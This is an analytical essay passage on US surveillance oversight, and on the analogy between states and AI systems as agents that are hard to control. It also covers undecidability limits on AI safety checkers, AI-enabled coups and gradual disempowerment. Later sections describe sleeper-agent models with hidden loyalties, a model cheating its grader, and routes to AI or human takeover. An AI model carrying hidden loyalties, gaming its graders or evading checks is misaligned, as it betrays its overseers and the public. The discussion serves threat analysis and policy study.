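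Secrecy can also hide the fact that a programme does not work. After Snowden's disclosures, officials said that NSA surveillance had helped stop more than 50 terrorist plots. The oversight board examined the classified files and reported in January 2014 that it could not find "a single instance" in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In one case the records arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the records.

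Three of the board's five members also concluded that the law did not authorize the programme. The other two disagreed, and argued that intelligence should not be valued only by the number of plots it thwarts, since it can also help investigators rule threats out. Their point is reasonable, but it is weak support for collecting the records of nearly everyone in the country. In 2015 a federal appeals court agreed with the majority that the law did not authorize the programme. In 2020 another appeals court upheld the taxi driver's conviction but added that officials' public statements about the programme's part in his case did not match the classified record.

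### Whether the apparatus runs itself

Michael Glennon, a law professor and former counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, thinks such programmes persist because elected leaders no longer run security policy. He begins *National Security and Double Government* (2014) by asking why Barack Obama, who campaigned in 2008 against much of Bush's security policy, kept most of it as president. His explanation draws on Walter Bagehot, who wrote in the 1860s that the British monarchy kept the public's reverence while the cabinet governed. Glennon argues that in America, Congress, the courts and to a large extent the president now play the monarchy's part, while several hundred managers in the military, intelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement agencies make the decisions. He calls these managers Trumanites, after Harry Truman, who signed the 1947 law that set up much of the system.

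Glennon attributes the weak oversight of these agencies to incentives rather than a conspiracy. Managers who exaggerate a threat face few consequences, but those who play one down may be blamed if an attack follows. Legislators and judges lack the expertise to contradict them and fear the same blame, so the safest course for each new leader is to continue existing policies. Glennon doubts that Congress or the courts could fix this, because they would first have to regain the independence they have lost. He is hardly more hopeful about voters, most of whom know almost nothing about the agencies.

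Jack Goldsmith had explained the same continuity differently in *Power and Constraint* (2012). He argued that Obama could keep Bush's policies because others had already forced Bush to change them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention, and in 2006 it struck down the military tribunals Bush had set up to try them. Congress then wrote new rules. The CIA's own inspector general investigated its interrogations, reporters exposed its secret prisons, and human rights lawyers sued for documents. By 2009 the remaining policies had survived years of scrutiny, and a new president had less reason to drop them.

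Goldsmith had been one of these checks himself. In 2003 and 2004 he ran the Justice Department office that advises the president on the law, and he concluded that part of the warrantless surveillance programme was illegal. He and other senior officials prepared to resign in March 2004, and Bush gave way. Glennon's theory would not lead anyone to expect government lawyers to overrule a president. The NSA stopped collecting records of Americans' internet communications in bulk, but it resumed in July, after the surveillance court secretly approved the same kind of collection under a different law.

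The telephone programme is a better test, because it was running in secret when Goldsmith published. The surveillance court had renewed it every few months and the intelligence committees knew about it, but these checks, which are the ones he describes, had not stopped a programme that appeals judges would later find illegal. After Snowden's leak, the checks worked much as he says: the watchdog reported, a court ruled and Congress ended the bulk collection. Glennon could reply that Congress replaced the programme instead of abolishing it, since the phone companies kept the records and the NSA could still request some. But the NSA gave up the replacement in 2019, after receiving records it was not entitled to. Goldsmith seems right about what happens once a programme is public, and Glennon is closer to the truth about the years before.

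### What secrecy can achieve

Some of the work that most people would want a security agency to do requires some secrecy. The historian of technology George Dyson gives the example of Corona, the first American spy satellites. From August 1960 they photographed the Soviet Union and dropped the film in capsules, which aircraft caught in mid-air. American politicians had been warning of a "missile gap", and official forecasts had predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In September 1961, drawing on Corona's photographs, intelligence analysts estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers.

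Dyson (2013), in *Three Additional Points*, calls the satellite programme a "much-needed damper on the Cold War arms race", which he thinks might otherwise have been even worse. This can't be tested, and any calming effect had limits, since the United States still went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles. But it is hard to see how the photographs could have made things worse, and secrecy helped to get them. If Soviet commanders had known what the cameras could see, they could have hidden launchers or timed their work to avoid the satellites.

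The success of the Corona satellites supports only a fairly narrow kind of secrecy. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official publicly described America's large lead in nuclear weapons, but the satellites stayed classified until 1995, so the public could learn the finding without learning the method. The satellites also photographed a foreign power's weapons, so their success doesn't justify hiding from citizens how their own government interprets the laws that protect them.

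Dyson made his points two months after Snowden's disclosures, and he was uneasy about the parallel. He thought reading the world's email might likewise show there were far fewer terrorists than people feared, but he wondered whether the "security-industrial complex" would tell anyone. The telephone records are not an encouraging precedent, since the public learned how little collecting them had achieved only because a leak led the watchdog to investigate.

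### Surveillance law and its overseers in 2026

The 2008 law that followed the wiretapping scandal added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the power now in dispute. Section 702 lets agencies order American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit their procedures to the surveillance court, which can approve them for up to a year. The government estimated that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the community site anoni.net. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can search some of the collected messages for information about Americans without a warrant.

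The FBI has misused this power. It has admitted to improper searches for people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and people arrested in the racial justice protests of 2020, Nextgov reported. In 2024 Congress required the FBI to approve each search for an American in advance, and every such search now goes through two audits. The number of searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The oversight board's staff found that 98.5% of the searches from April to November 2024 followed the rules. The staff also found that searches about sensitive subjects, such as politicians, journalists and religious groups, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. Some of these may have been innocent, since foreign hackers often target politicians and journalists, but the unclassified figures do not separate such cases.

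On 11 June 2026 the House of Representatives failed to extend Section 702, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted the lapse. One reason for it was that President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a loyalist who ran a mortgage agency, to lead the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that Democratic support for renewal collapsed.

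The surveillance continued anyway, because the surveillance court had approved another year of it in March and the 2008 law keeps existing orders in force until they expire, in this case on 17 March 2027. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee had asked the government to publish the March order within 15 days, but it was still secret in early December.

In November, intelligence officials asked Congress to bring the law back. Supporters in both parties hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress takes its seats (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). More than 25 civil society groups objected to that route and asked for a warrant requirement. Congress had not settled the question as of 18 November.

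In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the watchdog that exposed the weakness of the telephone programme. That left one member, the Republican Beth Williams, on a five-seat board that needs three members to conduct official business. Judge Walton, who had handled the telephone records in 2009, ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025), the appeals court above him, suspended his ruling in July. The two members' prospects worsened in June 2026, when the Supreme Court held that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. Their case was still before the appeals court in November, when James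 (2026) urged the judges to side with them in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

Disputes between the parties held up appointments to the board under Bush and Obama, and by early 2017 it was again short of members, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). Travis LeBlanc, one of the members Trump removed, said in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that a lone member can issue a statement in her own name but cannot issue a report for the board. The work left unfinished included an investigation into face scans and other biometrics at airports.

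The staff published their April 2026 review of Section 702 under rules for periods without a quorum. They praised the programme and worried that FBI employees might now be searching too little because they fear being punished for mistakes. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the review a "BethCLOB report", after Williams.

The surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general had both seen improvement in compliance in 2025, which supports the staff's findings. The staff's case for the programme's value is harder to assess. They report that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained information from Section 702. This measures how much officials use the programme, but not whether it changed the outcome of an investigation, which is what the full board asked about telephone records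 in 2014. The staff say the programme helped to avert several threats to life, but the details are classified.

### Harm and reversibility

The Church Committee's files document the worst harm in this record. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a series of covert operations to disrupt domestic political groups. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. In 1964 they sent Martin Luther King secret recordings of his private life, with a note that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. In 1969 an FBI informant supplied a floor plan of the Chicago flat where police then shot and killed Fred Hampton, a Black Panther Party leader. The CIA opened nearly a quarter of a million letters over twenty years, and an NSA watch list contained about 1,200 Americans, including opponents of the Vietnam War.

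The later programmes reached far more people but did less documented harm to each. The board found no evidence of bad faith in the telephone programme. It had also concluded unanimously in 2014 that Section 702 would be a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", because the law forbids agencies to target Americans or anyone on American soil. That conclusion holds only as long as officials obey the law. Even COINTELPRO did far less harm than the killings by totalitarian regimes.

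All three programmes in the table ended despite their secrecy, but Congress let the agencies keep their equipment. Church warned in a television interview in August 1975 that if a dictator took charge, the agencies' technology could make total tyranny possible and leave no way to fight back. Congress responded with rules about using the technology, and a government can change or ignore rules much faster than it can build a surveillance system.

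Expiry dates have been one of the more effective rules. Section 702 ends unless Congress renews it, while SHAMROCK had no such deadline and lasted thirty years partly for that reason. The agencies have had to return to Congress for votes, and legislators have used most of these renewals to change the law, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* describes. But letting the law expire may not end the surveillance. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen in the Senate urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to authorize surveillance to fill the gap.

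The changes since 2025 also point to a danger nearly opposite to the one Glennon described, in which security managers carry on whoever wins the election. A president who can dismiss the watchdogs and put a loyalist over the agencies has considerable power to redirect them. Past corrections depended on senators with subpoenas, judges and newspaper editors, none of whom a president could dismiss. They are still in place, and the House vote in June showed that legislators can still refuse. If Congress has not restored the law, then after 17 March 2027 the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each person they target under the surveillance act, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Outsiders may not find out for years how fully the agencies comply.

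## Whether states and intelligent machines fail in the same way

In the introduction to *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described the state as a kind of machine. He called it "an artificial man", bigger and stronger than the natural men who make it for their own protection, with sovereignty as its soul, officials as its joints, and reward and punishment as the nerves that move them. If Hobbes was right, people have lived with powerful artificial agents for centuries, and how well they have controlled states is evidence about how they might cope with intelligent machines.

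Hobbes recommended, more or less, that people give up the power to correct the state or shut it down, because he thought civil war was worse. In his account, people agree with one another to treat the ruler's acts as their own. The ruler is not a party to this agreement, so he cannot break it. His subjects have no grounds for complaint because they have authorized everything he does. But their duty to obey lasts only while he can protect them.

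In *The Handover* (2023), the Cambridge political theorist David Runciman builds on Hobbes to argue that modern states and corporations are artificial agents that people built to do things individuals cannot. A state can, for example, borrow money and repay it after everyone who signed the loan has died. Runciman treats the rise of these institutions as a first Singularity, and he thinks much now depends on how they will work with intelligent machines. His argument doesn't require a state to be conscious, only that it can go to war and that the decision binds citizens who opposed it.

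Peterson, Miller and Duettmann go further in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* and call corporations and nation states "today's existing superintelligences". They measure intelligence by the range of problems a system can solve. If someone passed problems and rewards through a window into a box, algae and fish inside would solve very few of the problems, a person would solve many more, and an industrial civilization would solve vastly more than the person.

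Peterson and colleagues conclude that civilization has already survived many superintelligences because they had different aims and none could dominate the rest. They would therefore spread advanced AI among many owners instead of trying to design one perfect ruler. But those earlier superintelligences were institutions with human staff, so their record is weaker evidence about institutions without one.

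The economist Bryan Caplan used the same comparison to play down the danger from machines. In a 2016 reply to Yudkowsky on the economics site Econlib, he agreed that AI systems might well turn out dangerously "un-nice", mainly because governments would deliberately build them that way. But he found this no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist.

### A principal who cannot see

Economists would call both risks principal-agent problems in which the agent knows more about its own actions than the principal does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the control of superintelligence in these terms in 2014. Hibbard's *Open Source AI* applies the same terms to officials, who act for citizens but may serve themselves, and argues that the designers of advanced AI are agents of humanity whether they like it or not.

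Peterson and colleagues list six ways a principal can keep an agent in line. Each has a version for secret agencies and one for AI models.

| What the principal does | With a secret agency | With an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Select the agent | Senators confirm directors, and agencies vet recruits | Developers choose which trained model to release |
| Inspect its internals | Committees and inspectors general read files | Developers can read every number in the model but can interpret few of them |
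| Limit its actions | Statutes and court orders | Restricted permissions and closed networks |
| Explain the request | Statutes, which an agency may interpret in secret | Instructions and training scores, which may miss what people meant |
| Reward cooperation | Budgets, promotions and the threat of prosecution | Higher scores in training |
| Monitor the effects | Audits, reporters and lawsuits | Logs and incident reports |

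States and intelligent machines fail in much the same way when people don't specify exactly what they want. Officials stretched the words "relevant to" in the Patriot Act to cover nearly everyone's phone records, and OpenAI's model learned to cheat its flawed grader. Both met the literal request in a way that most of the people who made it would have rejected.

The two differ more when it comes to inspection. Some of an agency's staff know what it is doing but are legally forbidden to tell, whereas there may be nobody who knows what a model is doing. Declassifying an agency's files can therefore solve much of the problem, as it did for the Church Committee, but people who have a model's published numbers may still be unable to predict what it will do. Overseeing a model also requires a science of how models work, and that science is still immature.

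### What a staff of people changes

Yudkowsky argues that corporations are not superintelligences in the sense that matters. A company that had to win at the board game Go in 2010 could have hired the best player in the world, but would not have played much better than that person. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. Large groups do much better at work they can divide up, such as designing an airliner, which no single engineer could do as well as Boeing. But adding people does not make a group think faster, and a company cannot redesign its employees' brains.

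The dispute is partly about the word "superintelligence". According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, Bostrom distinguished speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the collective form, but he reserved that term for systems much more powerful than any present human group. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that institutions work at human speed on tasks that people cannot split up. Their argument requires only the weaker claim that institutions are capable enough to be dangerous in similar ways, and states clearly are.

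Yudkowsky also points out that even a tobacco company consists of people, who would balk at a plan to turn everyone, themselves included, into paperclips. A state's staff would probably also refuse to carry out a policy that kills everybody, since they would die too. But officials and soldiers have carried out mass killings, some of them against their own fellow citizens, as in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge.

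Short of that limit, staff can still refuse orders, leak documents or change sides. Justice Department lawyers prepared to resign over warrantless surveillance in 2004, and Snowden exposed the telephone programme. Human institutions are also slow because orders pass through offices where people read them, which leaves time for someone to object or sue. No government can copy its best analyst or send a thousand identical officers abroad in an afternoon. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* adds that fences and other physical barriers work fairly well on people but are less reliable against software.

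Replacing the staff with AI could remove much of this difference. Suppose that 500 officials know about an illegal programme and that each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is more than 99%. If 500 copies of one model do the same work and would all act the same way, the chance is 1%.

Officials do not decide independently whether to expose wrongdoing, as the thirty years of Operation SHAMROCK suggest. Copies of a model might also decide differently from one another if they saw different files. A developer could train models to report crimes, which would make exposure more likely than with people. The outcome depends heavily on who controls the training, which is one reason some writers worry about AI-enabled coups.

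A state that automated its work would gain only part of the speed of intelligent machines and their ability to be copied. Software could analyse intelligence and issue orders in seconds, but troops would still have to travel and builders would still have to pour concrete. The state could copy its software analysts but not its territory. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines the extreme case for business, in which firms automate until they need no people and keep acquiring resources only to acquire more. The essay acknowledges that it probably goes too far.

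A state that replaced its staff with machines would also take on the machines' faults. Its rulers might no longer fear leaks, but they would rely on agents whose reasoning they could not inspect, and the same flaw could appear in every copy at once. The analogy between states and machines is therefore imperfect now but would become more accurate as states automated.

### Why no checker can be perfect

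Some writers have looked for a deeper resemblance in mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and others have applied his result to checking whether a superintelligence is safe, and George Dyson has applied it to a state that tries to detect dangerous ideas.

Suppose someone has written a perfect checker, C. Given any program and any input, C always finishes, does no harm itself, and correctly reports whether the program would do harm when run on that input. Another program, D, takes the text of a program as its input and uses C to check whether that program would do harm when run on its own text. If C reports "harmful", D stops without doing anything, but if C reports "safe", D does something harmful.

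When D runs on its own text, C is wrong whichever answer it gives. If C classifies the run as harmful, D does nothing, and if C classifies it as safe, D does harm. A perfect checker therefore cannot exist, however powerful the computer that runs it.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar program that defeats any verifier of alignment. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) reaches the result differently, using a program that runs another program, T, and then harms people. It does harm only if T stops, so anyone with a perfect harm checker could find out whether T stops, which Turing had shown to be impossible in general. The argument assumes that a superintelligent machine could run any program and that at least one of the actions open to it is harmful.

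### What the proof leaves open

The proof in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* is narrower than the title suggests. It rules out a checker that correctly labels every program as harmful or harmless. A checker that answers "harmful" whenever the answer is uncertain can still be right about every program it passes. The simplest such checker rejects everything. A better one would pass only the programs it could prove safe, but it would also reject some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by defining a machine as containable only if its controllers also let it act whenever it would do no harm.

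Engineers can also restrict what they build. Melo and colleagues point out that a simple neural network does a fixed amount of computation and then stops, so in principle someone could test it on every possible input. This is infeasible in practice because even a 300-bit input, about 37 characters of plain text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. They suggest instead using a judge program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The guarantee then depends on the judge, and somebody has to specify exactly what it should accept.

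Agents complicate this, because an agent runs a network in a loop that may never end. Limiting the number of steps makes the system checkable in principle again. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such restrictions would help with a superintelligence. Engineers have formally verified software for jobs such as train scheduling, but a machine meant to tackle epidemics or poverty would have to take the state of the world as input. The worry that a restricted machine would be less useful is reasonable, but it is not part of the theorem.

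The proof also doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated how hard such questions get with the "busy beaver" problem, which is to find the longest time that a very simple computer of a given size can run before stopping. They reported that about 40 cases remained unsettled for machines with five internal states. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled the five-state problem with a computer-checked proof that determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. Turing's theorem doesn't rule out such a result for machines of one size, although it does imply that no single method will work for every size.

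Peterson and colleagues give a more practical example, an operating system kernel called seL4. Engineers have formally proved its security, and it has withstood a staged attack by experts. The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as the engineers modelled it. The kernel's makers also designed it to be provable, whereas a trained AI model has no such design.

Chance offers another partial way around the problem. A checker that flips coins still cannot do what a perfect checker does, even if it is allowed a small chance of error on each program, because, as the security company Pentera explains, an ordinary program could replace it by working through every possible sequence of flips and taking the likelier answer. But a checker can still be right about nearly all the programs people run, and Alfonseca and colleagues accept that its error rate might be very small. Whether that is good enough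 depends on how often people use it. If each check independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 10,000 checks is about 63%. The error rate could also be much higher against a machine that knew how the checker worked and looked for its mistakes.

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that there can be no general method for recognizing a superintelligent machine. They rely on Rice's theorem, which covers only properties of what a program computes. They describe it as covering any property that some programs have and others lack, but anyone can check, for example, whether a program's text is longer than a page. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being intelligent, contained or moral. This objection does not affect the proof with programs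 C and D, which does not use Rice's theorem.

### Legg and Yudkowsky on provable friendliness

In 2006 Yudkowsky proposed looking for an AI design that could be proven to stay friendly to people however often it rewrote itself. One of his models was chip design. Makers cannot patch a chip after they sell it, so engineers use computers to check a formal proof that the design is correct.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, replied that September in a blog post called "Unprovability of Friendly AI". According to Hibbard's summary, Legg offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted to prove only that the AI would keep its friendly intentions.

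Hibbard thought this reply failed. He argued that an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, so a proof that limits its intentions must also show that it can achieve something physical. However, Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* reports that Legg's proof turned out not to be solid. Nintil doubted that anyone could design a provably friendly AI, and so had no obvious motive to belittle the proof.

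Yudkowsky seems right on the narrow point. A programmer can prove that a chess program always plays the move it rates highest without proving that it will win. Hibbard is right that such a proof fails if the hardware does, but the same is true of seL4, and engineers still find its proof useful. The greater obstacle for Yudkowsky was that someone would first have to define "friendly" mathematically. Developers now train their models, so there is also no short statement of a model's goals to prove things about.

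### Dyson and the detection of dangerous ideas

Dyson's essay *NSA* (2013) appeared in the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* a few weeks after Snowden's disclosures. Dyson thought that the ultimate aim of signals intelligence was to learn what people are thinking, and that records linking people to their contacts and searches might be enough for a good guess. The United States was already using such links to choose targets for drone strikes. He expected that governments would soon be tempted to target dangerous ideas directly.

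Drawing on Turing, Dyson then wrote that nobody can always tell what a program will do except by running it, and that likewise nobody can systematically separate truly dangerous ideas from good ones that look suspicious "without trying them out". A state with absolute power to protect itself from dangerous ideas would therefore also suppress original ones. Dyson called this the "fatal flaw in the ideal of a security state".

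Turing's theorem can be extended from programs to ideas only by analogy. It applies to programs because each has an exact text, which together with the input determines whether the program stops. An idea has no such text, and its danger depends on who takes it up and in what circumstances. The proof also requires a program that can run the checker and do the opposite of what it predicts, and Dyson does not show that ideas can do anything similar. The closest parallel is a suspect who knows what the watchers look for and avoids it, but most suspects never learn how they have been judged.

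A secret police force doesn't need a perfect checker either. It can arrest everyone who looks suspicious and accept that many of them are harmless. This fits Dyson's warning about original thought, and here his analogy does have an exact counterpart in programs. Any checker that always finishes and never passes a harmful program must reject some harmless ones, because no checker can be perfect. For ideas, though, the harm done by suppressing harmless ones has to be judged from historical evidence, since logic can't establish it.

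Ordinary statistics provide a better argument against mass detection. In a country of 300 million people where 300 are planning an attack, a system that judges 99% of people correctly would flag 297 of the plotters along with about three million innocent people. Only about one flagged person in 10,000 would be a plotter. A more accurate system would flag fewer innocent people, and investigators could narrow the list with other evidence. If Turing's theorem applied here, no such improvement would be possible, which is another sign that it doesn't fit this problem.

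Dyson proposed ending the secrecy and leaving the computers on. He suggested that reasonable people might accept a store of internet records for the police if an open court controlled access to it, much as the British accept visible security cameras. Openness would help suspects evade the system, but Dyson thought the most worrying suspects already assumed that someone was watching.

The technology writer Nicholas Carr replied to the essay five days after it first appeared. *Carr Responds to Dyson* (Carr, 2013) agreed with Dyson but called for the same openness from companies, because the NSA was relying on systems that internet firms had built to study their customers. In 2006 America Online had published three months of searches by more than half a million members, with numbers in place of their names. Reporters identified one woman from her searches within a few hours. In Carr's view,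 a stifling surveillance culture begins when anyone first records such data. A company cannot imprison people for their searches, but a government with that power may order the company to hand over the records.

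## How intelligent machines could free rulers from needing people

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig to protest against East Germany's communist government. Thousands of police and soldiers were waiting in the city, but they let the march pass, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, was one of the most thorough in history, but the government also needed armed men willing to shoot their neighbours.

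Every ruler so far has faced some version of this limit. Rulers need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, informers to report and workers to pay taxes, and all of them can refuse, stall or change sides. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). If machines could do this work, a ruler would need fewer people, and those no longer needed would lose their bargaining power.

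### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

In October 2005, well before modern AI existed, Bryan Caplan was asking what would make a tyranny last. He posted extracts on Econlib from his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, noting that the main totalitarian regimes had been fairly short-lived. Hitler's ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives and began to move towards a market economy.

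Caplan asked whether these endings were inevitable or lucky. In the Soviet Union and China, leaders less committed to total control took over after Stalin and Mao died. No foreign army removed either regime. To last, a regime therefore has to keep finding leaders who believe in it as firmly as Stalin and Mao did.

Caplan thought contact with freer countries made this hard. A totalitarian state that isolates its rising officials falls dangerously behind its rivals, but officials who deal with the outside world see how other people live and may lose faith in the system. He concluded that the main technological danger was anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and the main political danger was movement towards a world government, which would have no freer rivals. 80,000 Hours likewise single out technologies that would let totalitarian leaders rule for longer.

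AI could ease both halves of Caplan's dilemma. If machines did the research, a closed state could keep up with its rivals without sending its engineers abroad. An AI system trained to carry out a ruler's wishes would not age, so the choice of successor might matter less. This second possibility is more speculative, because somebody would have to maintain the system and interpret old instructions in new circumstances, and that person would have much of a successor's power.

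In the published chapter, which he quoted on Econlib in August 2008, Caplan estimated a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He called this his unconditional probability, meaning it reflected everything he knew at the time and did not assume any particular change in technology or politics. He admitted that it involved guesswork.

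Caplan's 5% estimate does not count a tyranny over half the world, or a global one that lasted 900 years, but it does allow a thousand years for the regime to appear. If the risk were spread evenly over that period, it would be about 0.5% per century, so it makes little sense to compare the 5% with a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100. Caplan also said he had never lost sleep over the possibility of such a regime.

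### Three ways a small group could use AI

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, examines how a tyranny might begin, whereas Caplan was mostly concerned with how one might survive. It considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to attempt a coup using such systems are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors.

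A ruler could need fewer people if he had an AI workforce loyal only to him. Armies will probably be cautious about replacing soldiers with drones and robots, but competition with other armies could rush them. A powerful head of state could then push for these systems to put his commands above the law. He might not even need robots, because loyal AI in government offices could help him take over gradually by watching opponents, censoring the press and spreading propaganda. Afterwards, strikes would have little effect if AI could do the strikers' work, and he could replace even the people who had helped him.

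AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the law and the public while working for a few people. Davidson and colleagues worry most about a company head whose research staff is largely AI. He could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models could do the same to their successors, until an army bought one. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models with a planted goal that stays hidden until they can act on it. A coup would also require the goal to survive several rounds of retraining and the army's own tests.

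The remaining factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI systems. Only a few organizations build them, and rising costs or a government takeover of the industry could reduce the number further. Once AI can do AI research, the leading project might gain a large lead, and its head could cite security to demand sole use of the best models. Coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions because the conspirators could keep other forces from intervening. Someone who could hack an army's autonomous weapons might need even fewer troops.

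*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, argues that this last route now looks like a near-term threat. Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, finds and exploits software flaws without human help. This hacking skill is real, but nobody has exclusive access to it, because OpenAI's models showed it too when they took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. The route also depends on armies first deploying large numbers of fully autonomous weapons.

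Davidson and colleagues use a short story set in 2030 to illustrate how the factors could combine. The American government puts all advanced AI development under one man, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him. He follows the advice of an AI system that nobody else can use and has every later model made secretly loyal to him. The army buys drones, tanks and communications systems built on those models. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House and the generals find they cannot cancel the robots' orders.

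### Machine takeover and human takeover compared

Davidson and colleagues set their account beside the usual account of how machines might take over:

| Step | Machine takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

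Both accounts begin with the invention of intelligent machines, and either machines or people could seize power by much the same methods, such as hacking, new weapons and concealment. Several precautions therefore work against both risks. An auditor who looks for hidden goals in a model may find one whether it arose by accident in training or an executive put it there. Davidson and colleagues also recommend publishing what models can do, monitoring them for suspicious behaviour, and securing them well enough that even senior insiders cannot tamper with training.

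A machine takeover happens because an AI's makers fail to control it, while a coup using AI requires a few people to control it successfully. Better methods of making AI obey its operator would reduce the risk of a machine takeover but could increase the risk of a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate challenge, and argues against the common view that everything depends on alignment.

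Developers could try to escape this trade-off by training models to refuse to help with a coup. Davidson and colleagues propose rules that AI systems should obey the law and should not help anyone insert secret loyalties. In the online discussion of their report, one participant suggested also never building a version that follows every order, even for internal use. Another objected that if a model defends fixed values that turn out to be wrong, people may be unable to change them. This participant wanted AI that people can always adjust, which leaves open who should have that power.

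### Losing influence without a coup

Both accounts in the table involve someone or something seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without such a seizure. They observe that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states could not run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people to run it.

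In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money from work. If AI did most of the work, less of the money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what they want.

States have depended on people in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they needed taxes and soldiers. Autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan educated their people because they needed skilled workers, and both countries later became democracies. Governments that live on oil revenue have less reason to respond to their citizens, because they need little tax and can buy the loyalty of the army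 and the rich. AI profits could have the same effect in any country.

This could happen without anyone intending it. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that does not, and an army may face the same pressure from a rival army. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence policy, which helps them automate more. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones. In the extreme case, politicians would lose control along with everyone else, so the process need not end with a dictator.

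In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a scenario in which an elite does benefit. He thinks the important question is "who controls those who control the AI". If production and military strength no longer depended on the size or skill of the population, the owners of AI would have less reason to support public education or a basic income, and might try to undo them. He compares this with the samurai, who lost their place in society once conscripted peasants had modern rifles, though they were the best swordsmen in the world. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome bad enough to deserve study.

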